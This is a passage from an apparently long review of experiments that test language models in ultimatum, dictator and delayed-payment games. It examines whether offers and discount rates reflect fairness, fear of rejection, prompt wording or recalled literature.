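GPT-3.5 Turbo's average offer of 62 percent is a problem for the Fehr–Schmidt model itself. A proposer who offers more than half loses money and falls behind the responder, and both lower the proposer's score. The larger offer also doesn't reduce the risk of rejection, because a Fehr–Schmidt responder always accepts an even split. A proposer would prefer to offer more than half only if its envy parameter were below −0.5, which means getting more than 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar of being behind.

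Rounding may explain some of these offers. With pots of $2 to $10 and whole-dollar offers, a proposer who always rounds half the pot up to a whole dollar offers 54 percent on average. That would explain Gemini's 51 percent and most of Llama 2 13B's excess over an even split (it offered 56 percent), but not GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers.

Rounding can't be the reason when the pot is $10,000. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They told each of six models whether it was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. They repeated each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as responder, or advise a person to accept. The last column of the table applies the envy formula to the average of those shares.

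| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share | Implied envy (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes: selfish ("Spock"), human-like, and "altruistic", in which the model gives away well over half. A single model can show more than one mode. In one of their regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 percent when it advised a person playing against an AI. Its average offer of 44 percent looks human-like only because it combines very different answers.

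No single envy parameter fits Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest Llama model, as both proposer and responder. Playing for itself against another AI, it offered about 68 percent of a $10 pot, which would require an envy parameter below −0.5. As responder in the same situation, its minimum acceptable offer was 23 percent, which implies a parameter of about +0.4.

The models' written rationales suggest that they offered more than half out of fear of rejection, although an altruist who puts more weight on the other player's money than on their own could make the same offers. Many of the rationales describe rejection as the main danger and recommend conceding more to avoid it. Mistral, advising a person who was playing against an AI, wrote, "A fair proposition could be keeping $1 for myself and distributing $9", and presented this as the way to maximise the chance of getting anything at all. In a revised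 version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect acceptance risk. If the rationales are a fair guide to how the models chose, these models made their most generous offers out of exaggerated fear, and fitting a guilt or altruism parameter to the offers would misdescribe them.

Asking a model which offers it would refuse doesn't measure its fear of rejection, as DeepSeek's answers show. DeepSeek advised people to offer an AI opponent about 10 percent. When it played as that opponent, the minimum it would accept was 27 percent of a $10 pot and 13 percent of a $10,000 pot. It would have rejected the offers it recommended, so either those offers weren't based on a forecast of the response or the forecast was wrong.

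### Stakes and opponents

In Araujo and Uhlig's data, the size of the pot often affected both offers and the smallest share a responder would accept, although in the Fehr–Schmidt model it should affect neither. Each tenfold increase in the pot lowered DeepSeek's offers by about 5 percentage points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 13, while Gemma's offers rose by 6. A proposer could reasonably expect people to refuse less when more money is at stake, so a change in offers alone needn't mean a change in preferences. But a responder doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction, and the smallest acceptable share fell by 5 to 7 points per tenfold increase for DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B, so an envy parameter estimated for those models with a $10 pot doesn't apply to a $10,000 pot.

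Offers also depended on whether the opponent was a person or an AI. Averaged over the other conditions, DeepSeek offered 27 percentage points more to a person than to an AI, whereas Gemma offered 24 points less. Human evidence on this is mixed. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. But in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players facing one opponent of each label opened with an average offer of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI players showed a similar gap, 3.2 against 2.6. The Fehr–Schmidt formula uses only the two players' payoffs, so to account for such gaps an experimenter has to fit separate parameters for each kind of opponent or assume different beliefs about what each kind will refuse.

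The extreme offers seem to be less common in consumer products. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and found average offers of 30 to 47 percent and none of the extreme modes. All five chatbots offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was a person, and accepted smaller shares of larger pots. Gu attributes the human-like offers to training that has led the models to behave as if they were human. But a selfish proposer who had read about how often people reject low offers might well make similar offers.

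Offers also differ by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found that Anthropic's models offer 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offer less. An average over "language models" therefore depends heavily on which companies' models are sampled.

### When the power to reject doesn't raise the offer

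In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games, the comparison needed to separate guilt from fear of rejection. They adapted a 2011 experiment, run in villages in Northeast India with pots ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a pot of 200,000. They also varied whether the model started with any money, and collected 150 answers for each combination.

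Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest pot), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the latter five don't distinguish between games where the other player can retaliate and games where they can't.

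This conclusion wouldn't follow if a model had merely given the same amount in the dictator and ultimatum games, because a proposer with a guilt parameter above 0.5 gives half in both and may understand the rules perfectly. But no combination of guilt, envy and beliefs in the Fehr–Schmidt model produces a lower offer when the other player gains the power to refuse. With a guilt parameter below 0.5, a player gives nothing as dictator, so the threat of rejection can only raise the offer.

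The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The ultimatum prompt follows the original human instructions and includes a fairly long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, but much more briefly. A model that was more persuaded by the longer argument would offer less in the ultimatum game, whether or not it understood rejection. The instructions may also help explain why the Indian proposers offered only 19 percent on average, about half the usual human figure. Even with this encouragement to be selfish, GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent and Sonnet 4.5 37 percent.

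DeepSeek-R1's play comes closest to that of a selfish player who fears rejection. It gave almost nothing as dictator and offered 4 percent on average in the ultimatum game, where its most common offer was a single rupee. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and in one example it considered how little it could offer. It wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally," and then noted that proposers in experiments tend to offer around 30 to 40 percent. Its estimate of the risk of rejection apparently came from published results on the same game, so a difference between dictator and ultimatum offers can reflect recalled findings as well as strategic reasoning.

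A model that has been told others can refuse may still propose something they will refuse. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One chose a plan to put to a vote, and a single no vote left every group with its fallback payoff. Ali reminded the proposer in the prompt that the plan needed three yes votes, but it picked a plan that benefited every group in only 6 of 60 games. Choosing at random would have done so half the time. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the figure rose to 31 of 60. This information didn't change the payoffs, so the proposer's original failures were probably at least partly due to not working out who would vote no.

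### Changing what a refusal pays

Responders' choices don't depend on forecasts, but a model may still have learned from the literature that people refuse low offers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this by changing the payoff from refusing. Twelve small open-weight models received the same offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, in two versions of the game. Responders who refused got nothing in the usual version and 40 points in the other.

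A selfish responder should now refuse anything below 40. Inequality aversion also predicts that a responder with the average human parameters would raise their minimum acceptable offer from about 24 points to about 38, assuming the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. A model that had merely memorised the human pattern would refuse only the same low offers as before.

Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its threshold where the new payoff required. This small reasoning model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, refused offers of 37 or less in over 95 percent of games and accepted 40 and above. Two other models moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, including 10 points when a refusal would have paid 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the new version it refused offers of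 up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly people's threshold when a refusal pays nothing. The envy formula would give a number for a threshold like this, but the number wouldn't describe a trade-off between money and inequality.

R1-Distill's result is consistent with the suggestion that reasoning ability brings play closer to economic theory. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, cites a 2024 ultimatum-game study that found this pattern. The pattern isn't universal, since GPT-5.1 made the highest offers of the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' experiment and was one of the five that responded to the threat of rejection.

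*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tests more recent frontier models in a related game, in which a seller can pay to adapt a product to a buyer's needs and the buyer then names a price. Once the seller has paid, its position resembles a responder's. Models from Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol lines accepted low offers in this role, and one Opus seller reasoned that the adaptation cost was "already spent". Opus sellers sometimes refused offers of zero. Any envy parameter above zero predicts these refusals, but a completely selfish seller could also refuse, since it loses nothing by doing so.

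## What happens to equal splits when the prompt changes

Most of the models in the Federal Reserve study offered about half as Player A. A dislike of unequal payoffs would explain this, but so would several other things. Half may be the most obvious number when a question mentions dividing a sum, which economists call a focal point. A model may recognise the game and repeat a result from the literature. Training as an assistant may make an even split the safe answer, especially for a system that has no use for money. Or the model may be responding to cues in the prompt about what the user is asking for.

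In the ordinary dictator game, several explanations for an equal split can predict the same offer. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change something in the prompt that should affect the offer under one explanation but not under another. Many rewordings change several such things at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Half as a number and half as an equal payoff

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, were among the first to describe a chatbot's even splits as fairness. They ran the dictator game on GPT-3.5 in June 2023 and found that it tended towards fairness more than human participants did. But Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that the prompt told the model to answer as an undergraduate. The offers may therefore reflect GPT-3.5's prediction of how a student would behave.

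Dodivers and Rafai repeated this experiment with a multiplier on the model's gifts. The table shows what three kinds of dictator would give from $100. The inequality-averse dictator has a guilt parameter above 0.8. The altruist maximises the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, so an extra dollar adds more to the sum when it goes to whoever has less.

| Dictator | Recipient gets 25 cents per dollar given | Recipient gets $1 | Recipient gets $4 |
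|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives half | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Inequality-averse | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Altruist | $20 | $50 | $80 |

An equal split in the standard dictator game could reflect inequality aversion, altruism or a focal point. When each unit given is worth more to the recipient, an inequality-averse dictator gives less and an altruist gives more. Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point and that altruism explained GPT-4o's better than inequality aversion did. If so, a guilt parameter fitted to either model's even splits would measure something other than guilt.

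The evidence against inequality aversion in GPT-3.5 is stronger than the evidence that it splits equally out of habit, because an altruist who maximises the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, instead of their square roots, would also give half whatever the multiplier. Both models are several generations old, and they already differed from each other.

Tests of consistency can't identify a habit of answering "half". Wang and colleagues had four models divide 100 points between themselves and another player in each of 25 rounds, with exchange rates that changed from round to round. They scored how closely the choices fitted some utility function, with 1 as a perfect score. The models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, while human averages in comparable tasks range from 0.860 to 0.967. But a model that ignored the exchange rates and gave away 50 points every time would also score exactly 1,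 because those choices maximize a logarithmic utility function that weights both players equally.

### Playing the game and advising a player

Some models gave very different answers when they advised a player than when they played the game themselves. Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout, for example, went from offering nearly half to recommending almost nothing. Cook and colleagues suggest that a model's role may strongly influence its behaviour.

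But besides changing the role, the adviser prompt adds a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. A fair-minded person who would share their own money might still advise a client with that goal to offer nothing. The drop is therefore compatible with a stable preference for equality, but also with a model that has no preference and gives whatever answer the prompt seems to call for.

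Two more prompts would help separate the effect of the role from that of the reminder: one with the reminder for Player A and one without it for the adviser. If models also offered nothing as Player A when given the reminder, their usual offer of half would depend on the prompt not specifying a goal.

In their dictator prompt, Polachek and colleagues told the models that the smallest offer earns the most. GPT-4 still gave 48 to 50 percent at every pot size, and GPT-4o gave 43 to 48 percent, so not being told the selfish answer doesn't explain their near-equal splits. However, the prompt also told the models to respond as a human would, which they may have taken as a request for generosity.

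Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to this prompt are harder to explain. It gave exactly half in all 300 runs with a pot of 20 rupees, and did the same with pots of 200 and 200,000. With 2,000 rupees, it gave exactly 20 percent every time. Neither a fixed dislike of inequality nor a fixed habit of saying "half" predicts this pattern.

The same researchers' ultimatum experiment provides more direct evidence of compliance. Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and one repeated the instruction near the end. The payoffs were the same in both, but in the regressions the repetition raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning includes guesses about the purpose of the question, such as "maybe the user wants to see if I understand the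 game theory solution". Later in the reasoning, an even split comes up because the instructions called for a human response, before the text leans towards offering 25 percent.

### The game retold as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also used prompt masks, which recast the game as a different situation with the same payoff arithmetic. In one mask, a currency trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. The trader receives the market value minus the discount if the buyer accepts, and the full market value if the buyer refuses. Offering no discount is the selfish choice, like offering nothing in the original game. In another mask, the user has yen left over from a trip to Japan and can sell them at a discount to a best friend or, in a second version, an acquaintance.

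Under both masks, the model says what someone else should do, so the adviser prompt is a closer comparison than the prompt in which the model is Player A.

| Model | Advice to Player A | Discount on the yen | Discount on a $100,000 currency position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 1% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 13% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 40% |

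The last column applies the paper's regression for the currency trader to the $100,000 position in one of the paper's examples. The regression uses the logarithm of the position's value, assumed here to be the natural log, so its intercepts (11 percent for OLMo 2 and 42 percent for Phi 4) are the fitted discounts for a position worth one dollar. The column's figures are rough because the regression has only 39 answers per model and estimates the effect of size imprecisely. Phi 4 still probably moved a long way from half, which isn't visible from its intercept alone.

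The masks made some models more selfish, but not all. OLMo 2's advice fell almost to zero in the currency trade, but Phi 4 Reasoning Plus recommended a slightly larger discount than the share it had advised Player A to offer. Both Llama 4 models recommended zero in the currency masks, down from only 1 or 2 percent when advising Player A.

Phi 4 gave strange advice on the yen, telling users to sell their money for about half its value. It may have been generous on the user's behalf, or the answer format may have led it to 0.5. Every prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1, so masking the dictator game doesn't remove the obvious midpoint. Asking OLMo 2 for a rationale lowered its recommended discount on the yen by 21 percentage points but made no detectable difference in the dictator game. The requested format puts the rationale before the number, so OLMo 2 may have worked through the trade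 before answering.

Cook and colleagues think the masks work at least partly by steering models away from the academic literature, which some of the models mention in their reasoning. But they don't try to separate recall from preference, and the masks change more than how recognisable the game is. The original prompt describes a pot that two players must divide and states what each will get. The currency prompt describes something the trader already owns and gives only the trader's payoff, so the model has to work out that the buyer gains from the discount. The buyer is also an institution that may already be rich. A person who dislikes inequality might well share a pot with another player but refuse to sell currency to a bank at half price.

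A model that recalls the literature also won't necessarily offer half. People in the dictator role usually give much less, so a model that accurately repeated those results would too, and one that repeated the theoretical prediction for selfish players would offer nothing. Phi 4's rationale suggests that it recalled ultimatum-game results instead, but recall could equally have produced Gemma 3's offer of zero.

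Gemma 3 moved away from selfish answers in another mask, where a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent. Its average answer in the two versions of this mask was a reduction of 12 to 13 percent. One version asks the tenant's adviser to predict what the landlord will offer, so the answer isn't a choice. Gemma 3 may have been giving a number that seemed normal for the situation, which would also explain why other models recommended small discounts in a currency market.

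Cook and colleagues say that finding effective masks took "substantial trial and error". If they kept the masks that made models more selfish, their results show that rewording a prompt can change offers a lot, but not how much a typical rewording would change them.

### Personas and system prompts

To test whether a persona could change the offers, Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional Americans from Nvidia's synthetic dataset Nemotron-Personas. They asked seven models to play the dictator game as each one and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The choice of persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 percent for any other model. Cook and colleagues conclude that personas can steer most models only to a limited extent.

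These percentages measure the share of variation explained, which can be high even when the offers barely change. Gemma 3 always offered zero without a persona, so almost any variation had to come from the added text. Moving the persona description between the system prompt and the user prompt also changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points.

For the other models, weak persona effects could mean a firm preference or a fixed habit. The reasons they gave did change with the persona. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 described an offer of 45 percent as "a practical approach that aligns with my professional values". It noted that it would keep the whole pot if the other player refused, then argued that its offer gave both sides an incentive to accept.

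Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed models' preferences but not the consistency of their choices. A model can therefore act as if it were maximising a different utility function under each prompt. Switching from open answers to multiple choice also significantly changed the results in about half of their games.

A persona is partly an instruction to behave differently, so following it doesn't show that the model had no preference to begin with. Zhang and colleagues compared two dictator-game prompts that were identical except for one word, which called the model either "generous" or "selfish". Any difference in offers must come from that word. But because the word tells the model how to behave, the comparison is a better measure of instruction-following than of what the model would do by default.

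System prompts pose a harder problem for the preference interpretation because they usually have nothing to do with sharing money. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a plain dictator game. They used eight system prompts, from an empty one to the long prompts used in consumer chatbots. With each prompt, they ran ten neutral wordings of the game ten times each.

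Most of the models typically split the money evenly whatever the system prompt. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long prompts written for DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas Claude's prompt had little effect. (The paper is inconsistent about the Llama and DeepSeek models, which it describes both as shifting and as stable.)

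Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, which neither inequality aversion nor fear of rejection can explain in a plain dictator game. Training to be helpful is a more plausible cause. A summary of Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum study suggests that such training may go too far, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also attributes some differences between models' and people's choices to training for honesty and helpfulness. The apparent generosity could also be a recording error, because Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own written answer into amounts kept and given, and a model could have mixed up the two.

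In the most telling comparison, Gemini gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". The players, rules and payoffs were the same, so a preference about payoffs can't explain the difference. Claude and DeepSeek, however, stayed close to an even split when the researchers changed the amounts and units.

### How much change a preference allows

People also give different amounts in different circumstances. A 2011 meta-study by Engel, which Einwiller and colleagues cite, found that anonymity and demographics affect how much human dictators give. Cook and colleagues point to experiments in which people gave less as the social distance between the players increased. A person can care about fairness and still care who the recipient is, so a change in giving doesn't by itself rule out a preference for fairness.

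Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, ran an online experiment with 1,195 people and found that hypothetical choices clustered around the even split more than choices with real money did. The same happened in a smaller experiment with higher stakes. Language models aren't paid, so people's hypothetical choices are the fairer comparison, and models may look less unusual beside them.

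Cook and colleagues have a reasonable case that the changes they observed are orderly. They designed their masks to imply increasing social distance, and offers generally fell as that distance increased, much as people's do. A preference that depends on context would produce that pattern. But the masks also differed in other ways. The two yen prompts differ in little except whether the buyer is a best friend or an acquaintance, and this made no detectable difference for any of the five models in the table. If social distance were driving the results, its effect should have been clearest between these two prompts.

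Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) defines robustness as making the same choices, in the same proportions, when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. It uses earlier data on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four games where players can cooperate or not. A story about friends sharing raised cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a story about business, after Gharagozlou reduced the effect by 30 percent to be conservative. Without that reduction, the figure would be about 44 points. This is a large change, but many people would also treat a friend differently from a business contact, and the definition counts a response to friendship as a failure just as it does a response to the spelling of a currency.

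Not every retelling changes a model's behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study, tested public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Retelling the game as a community project raised Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution only from 93.5 percent to 94.0 percent. But the researchers ran the new version only once, and contributions that high had little room to rise.

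To test fairly whether equal splits stay the same when the prompt changes, researchers could vary the currency, the objects being divided or the order of the sentences. Every version would keep the same decision-maker, stated goal, ownership of the money and answer format, and would spell out both players' payoffs. If the splits reflect a preference about payoffs, they should change no more than ordinary sampling noise would explain. Estimating how much the wording matters would take many different wordings, because repeating the same ten doesn't show how the model would respond to an eleventh. Changes that could matter to a fair-minded person, such as replacing a friend with a stranger, need a separate test in which people read the same prompts.

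Adding a multiplier to the disguised games would make the test more informative. Suppose two neighbours share a delivery of firewood, and the one who decides the split knows that the other's better stove gets four times as much heat from each log. If both care only about heat, a decider with a strong dislike of inequality would give away 20 percent of the logs, which equalizes the heat, while a model that habitually answers "half" would still give 50 percent. Published dictator-game results would not supply a ready-made answer.

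## Choosing between less money now and more money later

Experiments on patience are simpler than bargaining games because there is no other player. The model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In most experiments from 2023 and 2024, language models were less patient than people, but in one from June 2026 they were several times more patient.

### From a questionnaire item to a discount rate

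Researchers calculate the hyperbolic discount rate, k, from the point at which a subject switches between an earlier and a later sum. For example, if a subject is indifferent between $69 today and $85 in 91 days, k is (85/69 − 1)/91, or about 0.0025 per day. A subject's k is higher than that if they take the $69 and lower if they wait for the $85.

This item comes from a 27-question form that Kirby, Petry and Bickel used in a 1999 study of heroin users. The form doesn't search for each person's switching point. Its questions sit at nine levels of k, three to a level, and the scorer picks the k that agrees with the most answers. Here are five of the questions:

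| Choice | Extra for waiting | k if indifferent (per day) |
|---|---|---|
| $54 today or $55 in 117 days | 2% | 0.00016 |
| $54 today or $60 in 111 days | 11% | 0.0010 |
| $69 today or $85 in 91 days | 23% | 0.0025 |
| $40 today or $55 in 62 days | 38% | 0.0060 |
| $20 today or $55 in 7 days | 175% | 0.25 |

The heroin users had a k of about 0.025, and the control subjects, who didn't use drugs, about 0.013. With a k of 0.013, $100 due in a year is worth 100/(1 + 365 × 0.013), or about $17 today. With a k of 0.0016, the value measured for several language models, it is worth about $63. Both dollar values are extrapolations, since the longest delay on the form is about six months. Although a k of 0.0016 is patient by comparison, someone with that k would still turn down a 50 percent return over a year.

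### The first experiments

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that. The larger amounts were equivalent to earning 5 to 200 percent interest a year. Because the earlier payment was never immediate, present bias couldn't affect the results.

GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time, and its choices depended only on the length of the delay, not on the interest rate. It could compare the amounts, since its choices depended on them when both payments arrived at the same time. No discount rate fits choices like these, because every discounting formula predicts that a large enough later payment will make waiting more attractive.

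GPT-4's choices responded to the interest rate but were very impatient. When Goli and Singh stated the amounts in dollars, they estimated a discount rate of 119 percent a year, compared with 4 to 30 percent in human studies that used dollars. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the share of choices for the later payment from 16 to 34.5 percent, averaged over all 22 languages.

GPT-4 was also somewhat more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can describe future events without a special future tense. Earlier research had reported the same pattern in people. The estimated annual discount rate was 172 to 195 percent for these languages and 195 to 221 percent for the others. However, individual languages differed far more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29 percent of the time in Malay and 5 percent in Russian. The ranking of the languages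 also changed with the model and the type of prompt. GPT translated the prompts, so differences in wording may explain some of these results.

Another study from the same year found GPT-3.5 slightly more patient than people on a different task. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had it divide 100 points between a payment today and a payment in a month, over 25 rounds with different exchange rates. GPT-3.5's choices scored 0.997 out of 1 for consistency with some utility function, compared with 0.985 for people's. It put a weight of 0.504 on today's payment, compared with 0.513 for people, where 0.5 means valuing both dates equally. These weights imply monthly discount factors of about 0.98 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for people.

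This probably doesn't reflect patience. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 divide points between two risky assets, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. The corresponding weight was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four tasks, while people's weights ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. GPT-3.5 may have been applying one rule for dividing points between any two things, without treating time differently.

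GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the choices were presented. Chen and colleagues normally stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". GPT-3.5's consistency score for choices about time fell to 0.884 when they instead stated how many points equalled one unit, and to 0.908 when it had to pick from 11 ready-made divisions. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues didn't estimate preferences from these versions because they doubted that the choices reflected a well-behaved utility function.

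The waiting game that Ross and colleagues ran in 2024 covered much longer delays. Models chose between an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000 and $1,000 paid one month to 50 years later, in 217 combinations of sum and delay. To pass the competence test, a model had to value the $1,000 less the later it came and prefer some money to none however long the delay.

Of the nine models, only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. Four of the others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The three that passed all discounted future money more steeply than the human subjects of a 1991 study did. The hyperbolic curve fitted the two GPT-4 models closely, but it explained only 57 percent of the variation in Gemini's switching points, so a single k summarizes Gemini's choices poorly.

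### What a score of 0.0016 means

More recently, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-question form to several models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a study mainly of where time preference is represented inside one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all scored 0.0016, and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that language models discount three to eight times less steeply than the human controls. The lower figure of three comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user, so the range for ordinary prompts is about five to eight.

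Three models share a score of 0.0016 because the usual scoring method sets k to the geometric mean of two neighbouring levels on the form, in this case 0.0010 and 0.0025. A model gets this score if it mostly takes the immediate money at levels up to 0.0010 and mostly waits from 0.0025 upwards. Its k could be anywhere between those levels, so $100 due in a year could be worth anything from $52 to $73 now.

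A model can score 0.0016 without taking the delay into account, because on this form the questions with the longest delays offer the smallest extra for waiting. If a model ignored the delay and waited whenever the later sum was at least 15 percent larger, its answers to all 27 questions would match a k of 0.0016. For the three actual models, 25 of 27 answers fit the score.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for the Qwen models' switching points directly. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. The median is higher than the human figure of 0.013, so the model looks less patient than people in this search, although it looked more patient than them on the questionnaire.

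These two results don't have to conflict on any single question. If a model chooses $55 in a week over $20 today, the questionnaire shows only that its k for that choice is below 0.25. If the model then switches at $40 in the search, its k is about 0.14, which is below 0.25 but 11 times the human figure. But no single k describes all of Qwen3-4B's answers.

Step-by-step reasoning made the answers less sensible. With it, Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only 10 questions, and it once chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, but this can't be right for many of Qwen3-8B's answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B's questionnaire score implies that it chose to wait on at least 16 questions, yet the search found switching points on only eight. On the other questions where it waited, it probably either was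 willing to wait even without extra money or changed its answer more than once as the later sum rose.

Every prompt also assigned the model a character. The default was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so the scores may reflect the models' predictions of how such a person would answer. In another condition, the character was a heroin user in treatment. This raised k on the questionnaire by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the doubling that Kirby and colleagues found in people. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering as the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and explained that delaying gratification might help with recovery. In the search, the answers for this character included waiting 117 days for $54 when the same amount was available immediately.

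### Why the comparison with people reversed

To make the results easier to compare, the table converts them into what $100 due in a year would be worth today. It extrapolates from each experiment's own formula, so it's only a rough guide.

| Subjects | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|
| People in two Danish studies cited by Goli and Singh | $78–80 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | $63 |
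| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | $52 |
| GPT-4, Goli and Singh's choices in dollars | $46 |
| Human controls, questionnaire | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct search (median k) | $13 |

Excluding the direct search, the models' figures are closer together than the human ones. GPT-4 would have looked patient next to the questionnaire's human controls, and the three models that scored 0.0016 would have looked impatient next to the Danish subjects. Much of the reversal therefore seems to come from using different human benchmarks.

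The human figures probably differ so much because people discount small sums and short delays more steeply. The questionnaire offers at most $85, and some of its delays are only a week. Goli and Singh's human comparisons come from studies that, like their own, used time frames of months to years. A model whose discount rate varied less with sums and delays than people's does would look patient on the questionnaire and impatient in Goli and Singh's comparison.

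Newer models may also be more patient, but these experiments can't show it because old and new models weren't given the same test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 was slightly more patient than people, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation.

Coarse scoring explains why three models tied, but not why they scored lower than people, because the whole range from 0.0010 to 0.0025 is well below the human figure of 0.013. The measuring method does affect how models compare with people, since Qwen3-4B moved from one side of the human figure to the other when only the method changed.

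### Order, labels and deadlines in 30 models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues separately tested whether models' choices about time stay the same when details that shouldn't matter change. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. They swapped the order of the options, changed their labels from a/b to x/y and used eight framings, such as deciding for a household or as a committee. Most prompts also gave a time horizon and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit within it. Each model answered 960 prompts.

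The order made little difference to some models and almost completely determined the answers of others. These results are from prompts with no time horizon:

| Model | Chose the ten-year option when listed first | Chose it when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% |

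Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 55 percent of the time overall, but it mostly chose whichever option came second. Testing only one order would have made it look either very patient or very impatient, and pooling both orders could have made it look close to indifferent. A truly indifferent model might also choose by position, but that explanation is unlikely here because the model would have to be indifferent between $20,000 and all three of the larger sums.

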